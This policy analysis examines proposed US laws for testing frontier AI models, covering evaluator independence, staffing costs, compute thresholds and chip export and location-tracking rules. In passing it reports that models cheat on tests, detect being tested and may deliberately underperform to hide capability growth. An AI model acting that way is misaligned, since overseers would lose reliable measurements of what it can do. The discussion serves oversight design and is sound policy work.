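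Political independence is just as hard to secure. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that took up AI risk early. An official who licenses verifiers could use such complaints to exclude a competent but critical verifier. Under the July bill, an Under Secretary appointed by the Commerce Secretary would issue the licenses, and expert panels would only advise on licensing.

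Government testers don't depend on developers for business, and they can use classified knowledge of weapons. There is a precedent for placing them inside companies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at nuclear plants and moves them after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. AI evaluators would probably need a much shorter limit, because the companies could offer them several times their salary. Embedded evaluators would also be open to political pressure. The administration stopped the US center's reports in June 2026, and a future administration could just as easily tell them what to find.

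Cantwell's aide suggested dividing the work by subject. Government experts would test whether models can help with biological or nuclear weapons, and private groups would test whether agents deceive their operators or escape. This seems better than using one type of tester for everything, because people with clearances would handle the secrets and researchers would handle the newest questions in their field. A developer would also have to satisfy two testers with different sources of funding.

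The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than the public. For example, a company might use a certificate from a weak audit to defend itself in court after an accident. Congress could prevent this by stating in the bill that passing an assessment is no defense against a claim for damages.

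### The evaluation clearinghouse

Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, propose keeping private auditors but no longer letting developers choose them. A federal clearinghouse would set minimum standards, accredit auditing firms that met them, and pool fees from AI companies that opted in. When a model such as Heron needed an audit, the clearinghouse would assign the firm.

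There is good evidence for the idea from a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat part of their work. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report a polluting factory as compliant, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

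AI audits differ from Gujarat's pollution audits in ways that weaken the comparison. Checking a chimney twice gives nearly the same reading, so a dishonest auditor is easy to catch, but two honest teams can get different results from the same AI model. Gujarat also had plenty of auditors. If only three or four firms can test a frontier model, and each has worked for most of the developers, assigning auditors at random won't achieve much at first. The fees are meant to help new firms enter the market.

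The proposal's weakest point is that participation is voluntary, because a developer that expected a bad audit would have the most reason to stay out. Congress could fix this by making the clearinghouse the only way to meet the testing requirement in FRONTIER or MONITOR. Garcia and Siegel Singh chose private auditors partly because they think two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, have reduced the expertise and independence of federal agencies. But the clearinghouse would also be federal, and an administration that wanted to influence the results would only have to influence the list of accredited firms. The auditor assignments would therefore have to be random and public.

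### Objections and replies

Companies' first objection is that waiting a month for a tester would take a month off the American lead over Chinese developers. In May, the US center estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, so a 30-day wait would use up about an eighth of that lead. In cyber abilities, the center found GLM-5.2 only about four months behind one leading American model, so the same wait would use up a quarter. These are upper limits, since developers already test their models for weeks before release and officials could test at the same time. Delay would also keep the new model from defenders, who want to use it to find and fix flaws in their software. Giving it to trusted partners first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, avoids much of this problem.

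Testing would cost the largest developers little compared with what they spend on AI. A company in the top FRONTIER tier spends at least $10 billion on AI over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. If the government spent $100 million a year testing seven companies and charged them the full cost, each would pay about $14 million, or 0.4% of its AI spending. Duplication is a more reasonable complaint than cost. Representative Scott Peters, who supported the July bill, praised its "clear, uniform" standards in a release from Rep. Obernolte's office. The December bills leave stronger state laws in place, so a developer might face one federal test and several state ones. A clause letting states rely on the federal test results, while keeping their own rules on how to respond to them, would avoid most of the duplicated work.

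The same $14 million would be a serious burden for a company with $60 million in revenue, which is why opponents say that mandatory testing entrenches the largest firms. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". High thresholds would exempt most start-ups, which would never come near $1 billion in AI spending, but they also create the gaps described above, because a small company can build a dangerous model. Basing duties on what a model can do, with the government paying for a small developer's first test, would be fairer than basing them on revenue alone, though it would cost the government more.

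A deeper objection is that the tests aren't good enough to support legal decisions. Evaluators can have every kind of access and still produce a result that nobody can interpret, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argues that frontier AI exposes the limits of current testing. Models cheat, detect that they are being tested, and score higher when somebody finds a better prompt.

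Even a decent test would produce many false alarms. Suppose that 5 of 100 models are dangerous, and that a test catches 80% of those but also flags 10% of the harmless ones. It would flag four dangerous models and about ten harmless ones, and miss one dangerous model. Most of the flagged models would therefore be harmless, so a developer would deserve a second test before losing a product.

The weakness of current tests is a reason for officials to use the results carefully, and it is a stronger objection to some bills than to others. A successful attack can justify an emergency order even if the test is crude. MONITOR's approvals and SAFE's standards both require somebody to conclude that a model is safe enough, which is the conclusion that today's tests support least well. FRONTIER could work with weaker tests, but it also makes less use of their results. Waiting for better science could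 slow that science, because evaluators can improve the tests only with access to the newest models.

Finally, some people fear that compulsion would end the cooperation that the US center now enjoys. Companies that now volunteer information might instead respond through lawyers and disclose only what the law requires. The EU AI Office's shift from friendly contacts to formal requests in August 2026 suggests that the tone does change. But voluntary cooperation is least reliable when a developer has something to hide, and it already depends on fear to some extent, given what happened to Anthropic in June. Bank supervision offers a useful model. Examiners have a legal right to see a bank's books, but the law keeps most of what they find confidential, and banks still talk to them every day. An AI evaluator following this model would keep secret methods and trade secrets confidential but publish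 whether the model passed.

The industry group NetChoice raised a related fear that the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing rules could expose trade secrets. Embedded evaluators under SAFE would see even more confidential information. A cooling-off period before they could join a competitor would help protect it, but would also make the jobs harder to fill.

### How many people the regimes would need

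None of the sponsors has offered a public staffing plan to match these duties. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* makes this complaint about the July text, which introduces its new Under Secretary in a list of definitions. A rough estimate for SAFE can start from the number of tests:

testers = developers × models a year × people per test × weeks per test ÷ 44

The 44 is the number of weeks one person works in a year. Because releases tend to bunch together, the table adds 50% more testers. It also adds evaluators stationed permanently at each company, staff who write tests and standards, and 30% for lawyers, security and management. The cost per person, $454,000, comes from IFP's estimate for the US center. The other inputs are assumptions, chosen to show the range.

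| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| Models tested per developer each year | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Each test | 8 people for 3 weeks | 12 people for 4 weeks | 15 people for 6 weeks |
| Testers, with the extra half | 12 | 69 | 368 |
| Permanent evaluators at companies | 10 | 28 | 60 |
| Test and standards writers | 40 | 70 | 120 |
| Total staff | 81 | 217 | 712 |
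| Cost per year | $37 million | $99 million | $323 million |

The middle case is close to the $100 million a year in the June draft and about ten times the center's current appropriation. The number of models is the input most likely to be wrong, because SAFE covers internal deployment and a laboratory may use many experimental versions of a model for each one it sells. If every version needed a full test, even the high case would be too low. Evaluators would need a quick check for minor versions and a rule for when a change is big enough to require the full test.

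FRONTIER would need fewer officials, because verifiers paid by the developers would employ most of the testers. If Commerce had 18 people to license and inspect six verifiers, 25 technical staff to repeat disputed tests, 15 people for rules and emergency orders and six to read assessments, plus the same 30% for support, it would need about 83 people and $38 million a year. MONITOR would probably need about 20 more people, since officials would have to approve or refuse every release. Cutting the 25 technical staff to save money would be a mistake, because Commerce could not tell a good verifier from a bad one without them.

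The organizations carrying out the three bills would compete to hire the same people. Private verifiers could pay more than the government, and developers could pay more than either, so a law that created private verifiers and a government testing office at the same time might leave both short of staff in its first years.

### SAFE's 18-month wait

The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost as soon as SAFE became law, but most of its other measures would start 18 months later. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. If the president signed it in June 2027, embedded testing might not begin until December 2028, a month before the next president takes office. Hashim reported in October that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, has said AI might be fully able to improve itself in 2027. If Clark is roughly right, the bill's main protections would come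 too late for the event its sponsors most want to prevent.

Some of the wait is hard to avoid. The US center has perhaps 20 to 35 people, so it would have to add more than ten a month to reach 217 in 18 months, in a field where the government struggles to recruit. Many of the new staff would need security clearances. Federal agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, take comments and answer them before the rule binds anyone. If Commerce rushed a standard, a developer could ask a court to strike it down. The EU gave developers of general-purpose models a year before their duties began and another year before it could fine them.

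But some of the measures need less preparation than others. Incident reporting needs only a deadline and a place to send the reports. The largest developers already publish safety frameworks under California law, so a federal requirement to do so could start within months, and the July text of FRONTIER allowed a year at most. Evaluators could also begin with the cyber and biological tests that the center runs now, without waiting for formal standards.

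The right of access is the most urgent of these, because for 18 months the Secretary could use the emergency power to stop a model but would probably have no right to examine one. Without that right, the Secretary would have to rely on voluntary tests, leaks or a rival's complaint, much as in June 2026. If Congress gave evaluators access from the day the bill became law and delayed only the binding safety standards, the Secretary would at least have test results to act on.

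## What a role in regulating computing power would involve

In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of advanced AI chips, but no federal rule in force requires a developer to report a large training run or limits its size. The SAFE AI Act would let the US center require developers to set limits and keep to them. To enforce those limits, the center would need engineers who understand data centers, records of who owns which chips, and a legal right to check the data centers and the records, and it has little of this today.

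### Four forms of regulation

Governments can regulate computing power, or "compute", in four main ways:

- A threshold puts extra duties on any developer that trains a model with more than a set number of operations.
- A reporting rule makes developers tell the government about large training runs, and makes owners of large data centers declare them.
- Controls on chips and cloud access determine who may buy advanced chips or rent them over the internet.
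- A limit on use caps the computing that a developer may put into a model, or how fast that amount may grow.

| Form | Who holds the power in the US | What an evaluation body could add |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | State legislatures, such as California's; Congress has set none | Tests of models near the line, and advice on when to move it |
| Reporting | No federal rule in force; BIS proposed one in 2024 | Checks on whether the reported figures are plausible |
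| Chips and cloud access | BIS for chips; it does not treat cloud rental as an export | Estimates of what a given number of chips could train |
| Limits on use | Nobody | Measurements of how fast models are improving |

In the European Union, the Commission already applies a threshold and receives reports.

### From a model's size to a number of operations

In symbols, the usual rough estimate of training compute is C ≈ 6ND, with N for parameters and D for training tokens. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore takes

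C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

That is more than three times the European threshold but about a third of the 10²⁶ threshold in California's law and the July text of the FRONTIER Act. The developer would therefore have extra duties under the European rules but not under California's law.

A "mixture of experts" model sends each token through only some of its parameters, so N should count only those used for each token. If the 400-billion-parameter model used 40 billion per token, its estimated training compute would fall to 3.6 × 10²⁴, below both thresholds. Several laboratories have adopted this design and say it greatly reduces their computing costs, according to *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a legal article on compute thresholds.

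Officials usually can't work out C this way, since companies often keep N and D secret. They have to start from the hardware.

### What an inspector could see

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. In a large training run it might manage 40% of that, because chips spend time waiting for data from one another. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, 100,000 chips would need

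10²⁶ ÷ (10⁵ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 29 days

to reach 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are at least twice as fast, so a developer could do the same job in a month with half as many.

A site like this is hard to hide. Including servers and cooling, 100,000 H100s would draw roughly 150 megawatts, about as much as 120,000 American homes, and satellite images would show the cooling plant and the power lines. Electricity use could also hint at what the chips are doing, because a training run keeps nearly all of them busy day and night, while the load from serving customers rises and falls with demand. But a company can fill the quiet hours with other work, so a steady load doesn't prove that anyone is training a model.

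An inspector inside the building could count the chips, compare their serial numbers with sales records, and look for the fast network links that a large run needs. From the count, the inspector could rule out any run larger than 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations, the most the chips could perform in 29 days at full theoretical speed. The operator could equally have used the chips that month for ten runs of 10²⁵ operations each, or to answer customers' questions.

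To tell these apart, the inspector would need the company's own records of which chips ran which job, and a way to check that the records were genuine. Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, proposed a way to check them in 2023. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model it was training, the developer would keep a record of the whole run, and inspectors would check that fingerprints from a sample of chips matched the record. No government requires this yet.

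Even a perfect inspection would show only how much computing power went into a model, so someone would still have to test the model to find out what it can do.

### Two American rules that did not last

President Biden's order of October 2023 made developers report any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. For models trained mainly on biological data, such as gene sequences, the threshold was 10²³. Companies also had to report any cluster of chips in one data center with a theoretical speed of at least 10²⁰ operations a second, which is what 100,000 H100 chips can do. The order also provided for reports on foreign customers' use of American cloud services, as Caixin Global's *US House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026) recounts.

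BIS drafted a permanent version of the reporting duty in September 2024. Companies would have reported every quarter on their large training runs and computing clusters, including those planned for the next six months. BIS could then have asked how they protected the model's weights and for the results of their red-team tests. It expected the rule to affect no more than about 15 companies. BIS had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

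BIS had nobody to test the models. For an evaluation body, the six months' notice would have been the most useful part, because testers could have prepared new tasks for a much larger model before it existed, instead of hearing about it from the developer a few weeks before release.

The chip diffusion rule, which BIS issued in the last days of the Biden administration, was far more ambitious. It let 18 allies buy American AI chips fairly freely, capped sales to most other countries, and kept the existing bans on China and Russia. It also required a license to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it was withdrawing the rule. It argued that the rule would have burdened American companies and offended dozens of friendly governments.

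Both rules came from the executive branch, and a new president ended both within four months. Reporting takes little work for a company that already knows its figures. But a reporting duty is most useful when it lasts long enough for officials to see a trend, so it needs a statute more than most rules do.

### Chips, cloud access and the defense bill

BIS has firmer authority over chips. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main legal basis for American controls on "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It lets BIS require companies to get a license before shipping AI chips to a country such as Malaysia, and punish those that ship without one.

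A Chinese company that rents the same chip over the internet is harder to regulate, because BIS does not consider cloud computing services to be exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, would let BIS require licenses for remote access and impose penalties. BIS could act where use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, a test quoted in Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. A similar bill passed the House in 2024, but the Senate never voted on it.

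Evaluators could help BIS apply that test. Suppose a foreign company asks to rent 5,000 chips for 30 days. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, together they would perform about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, too few to train a leading model from scratch but more than enough to retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards. A license officer who compared that total only with 10²⁶ would think the request harmless, but a tester who had retrained such models could explain what the customer might do with the chips.

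Congress is now close to passing much broader controls. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from diverting American chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026 (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*). In July lawmakers moved to put it and two other export measures into the annual defense bill, and Beijing protested (Chow (2026), *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures on 3 December, after months without publicly supporting them.

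*New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reported on 9 December that the House's final text of the defense bill includes three measures restricting access to chip technology. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and some other countries for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would push allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. The third measure would make the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access to AI chips, according to Chris McGuire, a former White House official quoted in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026).

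The bill was not yet law on 9 December. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, led a lobbying effort that got a similar measure removed from that year's defense bill. Nvidia is in a weaker position this time because its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has just faced hostile questions in Congress about smuggled chips.

### How a chip location check works

The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Secretary require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips abroad within a year of enactment. The mechanism could be an inspection of the buyer's data center, a signed statement from the company, or a signal from the chip itself. The March text, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), applies the duty only "to the maximum extent practicable", so the Secretary would have a good deal of discretion.

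The chip's signal, or ping, works by timing. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in fiber-optic cable travel at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so

maximum distance ≈ (round-trip time × 200,000 km per second) ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within five milliseconds, the chip is within about 500 kilometers of the server and can't be in mainland China. A slow answer is harder to interpret, because the chip may be far away or the network may be congested. A smuggler who managed to copy a chip's secret key could also leave a device in Singapore to answer for the chip in Shenzhen.

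Informed people disagree about whether chip tracking is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor and a member of the House Science Committee, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment, so Foster's account is suggestive at best.

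A public laboratory could settle much of this argument by buying chips, moving them around and trying to fake their location. NIST would be a natural choice, because it already tests security equipment and both sides would take its results seriously. The original version of the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) called for the Secretary to issue standards for these mechanisms. But the work needs specialists in hardware security, who are more likely to be in NIST's other laboratories than in the center.

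Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out that the text of the inspection option refers to "periodic" audits, and a buyer who knows when inspectors will come can move chips in or out beforehand. The wording would still allow surprise visits, so Commerce could provide for them in its rules without going back to Congress.

### SAFE's limits on growth and inputs

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published an outline on 19 November and the draft text on 2 December. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), which announced the outline, mentions safety frameworks, incident reports and emergency powers. The draft goes further. In the passage that Hashim and colleagues quote, the center could require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' abilities grow, or on what goes into developing the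 models, and to maintain "specified levels of meaningful human oversight".

The passage does not specify who would set the limit. A company might propose its own limit and the center hold the company to it, or the center might set the limit itself. In the second case, a technical office of 20 to 35 people would have a say over the pace of an entire industry.

A limit on inputs is easier to apply. The center might allow a developer's next model three times the training compute of its last, so a developer that had used 10²⁶ operations could use up to 3 × 10²⁶. The developer could check its plans against the limit before training began, and an inspector could check the reported total against the chips used. But if better methods doubled what each operation achieved, the developer would in effect have six times as much compute, so the limit would slow spending on computers more than it slowed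 progress in AI.

A limit on capabilities addresses the danger directly, but capabilities are much harder to measure. On the scale that the US center uses to compare models, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a task. Suppose the center allowed a rise of up to 200 points from one model to the next. If each score could be wrong by 50 points, the measured rise could be wrong by 100, half the amount allowed. A developer also can't be sure of a model's score until it has paid to train the model, so it might break the rule by accident.

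The developer would also have an incentive to make the growth look small by getting its old model to score as high as possible and its new one to score low. Evaluators would have to watch for developers withholding the best software or instructions from the new model, and for models that deliberately did badly. One remedy would be to keep the old model's score from the center's first test, and to let only government testers test the new one.

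The draft refers to what goes into development as "inputs", which could cover more than chips. It might include the number of AI agents doing research at a company, or the computing power they use. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this term, combined with the clause on human oversight, would in effect allow the center to ban fully automated AI research. The center could, for instance, require a person to approve every change to the code that trains a new model. Evaluators would then have to check whether people were really reviewing the changes before approving them. If agents proposed 5,000 changes a day and ten people shared the approvals, each person would have about a minute per change.

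OpenAI has suggested a milder role in its blueprint for federal law, which would make the center the government's main body for measuring "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build better ones, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). The government would need such measurements before it could enforce any limit on recursive self-improvement. Dario Amodei's proposed waiting period between generations of models would be simpler to enforce, because an inspector would mainly need to check dates and which model the engineers were using.

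A developer would probably challenge a strict limit in court. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that a federal agency needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political importance. SAFE explicitly allows limits, which helps, but a court might still ask how the center chose a particular number. Congress would strengthen the center's case by writing an initial limit, and the reason for it, into the law.

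### Does compute still measure anything useful?

Critics are right that efficiency gains make fixed compute thresholds less effective. If the operations needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations could be matched three years later with about 3.7 × 10²⁴, which is below even the European threshold. A fixed threshold could therefore cover the first model but not an equally capable later one. Lowering the threshold every year would help, but it would also bring in more small companies and more harmless models.

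Developers also improve models after the main training run, for instance by having them practice on problems and rewarding correct answers. The estimate 6ND leaves out the computing power this uses, but a law can include it. California's SB 53 counts the computing power used for the original run together with that used for later fine-tuning and similar changes, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by relabeling the last part of training.

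Computing power that people spend when they use a model is a bigger problem. Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at UK AISI's hacking tests as it approached 100 million tokens per attempt. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it processes, so an attempt of that length with the 400-billion-parameter model above would take

2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10⁸ = 8 × 10¹⁹ operations

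That is about 1/450,000 of the training compute, and a single chip could do it in two or three days. No threshold on training compute would distinguish a user who gives the model one million tokens from one who gives it 100 million. Testers can account for this difference by measuring the model's ability at several levels of effort, which is one reason to involve them.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher", is probably the most serious problem for compute thresholds. Training a student with 70 billion parameters on two trillion tokens would take about 8.4 × 10²³ operations, less than a tenth of the European threshold, however much compute the teacher had used. A law could add the teacher's compute to the student's. That would work inside one company, but if a rival collected the answers through a public website, officials might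 not know how much compute the teacher had used, or even which model it was.

A reporting rule that applied to models would still cover training runs split across several sites. If a developer spread the 29-day run over ten sites with 10,000 chips each, every site would have only a tenth of the speed that made a cluster reportable under Biden's order. But the model would still take 10²⁶ operations in total, so the developer would have to report it. Splitting would mainly help a developer that was willing to lie, and to catch one, officials would need records from every data center and cloud company involved, because each would hold only part of the evidence.

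These objections are strong against a rule that treats compute as a measure of danger, but much weaker if regulators use compute only to decide which models to look at first. LawAI, a legal research institute, calls thresholds "an excellent initial filter" and recommends combining them with tests of what a model can do. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) likewise treats thresholds as a means to an end and calls for some procedure to keep them up to date.

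A developer whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations might have to give evaluators access for a quick test, and only models that did well on dangerous tasks would face the heavier duties. Evaluators would also test a sample of smaller models each year, particularly distilled ones. The revenue threshold in the Great American AI Act draft is a weaker filter because a company's revenue, though easy to check in its accounts, has little to do with what its models can do.

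LawAI also recommends naming a capable body to update the threshold, and an evaluation body would be well suited to the job. Each year its staff could compare new models' scores with their training compute and find the least compute used to train a model that gave serious help with, say, a biological weapon. They would then recommend a threshold somewhat below that amount. They could do this with the tests they already run and a training compute figure from each developer.

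### What the center would need

Advising on a threshold would take a few more people. Checking reports and enforcing limits would take a new division, with engineers who have run large clusters, specialists in chip security and networks, and investigators who can trace sales through shell companies. IFP's figures imply a cost of $454,000 per employee, so a team of 25 would cost about $11 million a year, more than the center's whole appropriation for 2026. The engineers would be as hard to hire as AI researchers, because the companies building data centers want the same people.

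The center would also need data from several sources, because no single one is enough to show what a company is doing:

- sales records and serial numbers, from chipmakers and BIS
- the power use and layout of large data centers, from their owners and electricity suppliers
- customers' identities and large orders, from cloud companies
- N, D and the job logs for each large run, from developers

If chip sales suggested that a company had 200,000 chips but its reports accounted for only 120,000, the inspector would know to ask about the other 80,000. Cloud companies would probably resist strict identity checks, because the checks cost money and customers worry about privacy.

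The largest change would be to the center's legal powers. It would need authority to demand these records, punish false reports and inspect sites. American officials generally need the owner's consent or a warrant for such inspections. The center would also need permission to use what it learned. If Congress passed both SAFE and H.R. 9363, with its ban on regulatory use of developers' information, a developer could argue that the center had no right to act on the reports it received.

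### The case for leaving the job to BIS

BIS already has much of what the center would lack: a statute, a licensing system, investigators, some officers abroad and regular contact with the main chipmakers. Willful violations of export law can bring up to 20 years in prison. If the defense bill passes, Commerce will have to build a system for locating chips, and building a second one at the center would be wasteful.

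Leaving the job to BIS would also protect the center's access to models, because a developer that expected the center to cap its next training run would have a strong reason to reveal less about its current one.

But BIS is an export agency. Its powers apply when a product, or knowledge about it, goes to another country or a foreign person, so it could not use them to limit a training run by American engineers in Texas. It also has few staff who can judge what a model can do, a weakness when Commerce restricts finished models, as it did with Anthropic's in June 2026.

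Congress could pass a statute making BIS responsible for collecting reports on training runs, since BIS drafted a rule for this in 2024. The statute would also require BIS to pass every report to the center. The center would advise on thresholds and license tests, and BIS would have to respond to that advice in writing, as the Secretary of Transportation must respond to the accident investigators.

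Limits on growth fit this arrangement less neatly because they depend on measurements that only evaluators can make. The Commerce Secretary could set the limit and answer to Congress for it, while the center measured growth and published the result. The center would have less power than SAFE's draft gives it, but a developer that disliked the limit would have less reason to attack the center's measurements.
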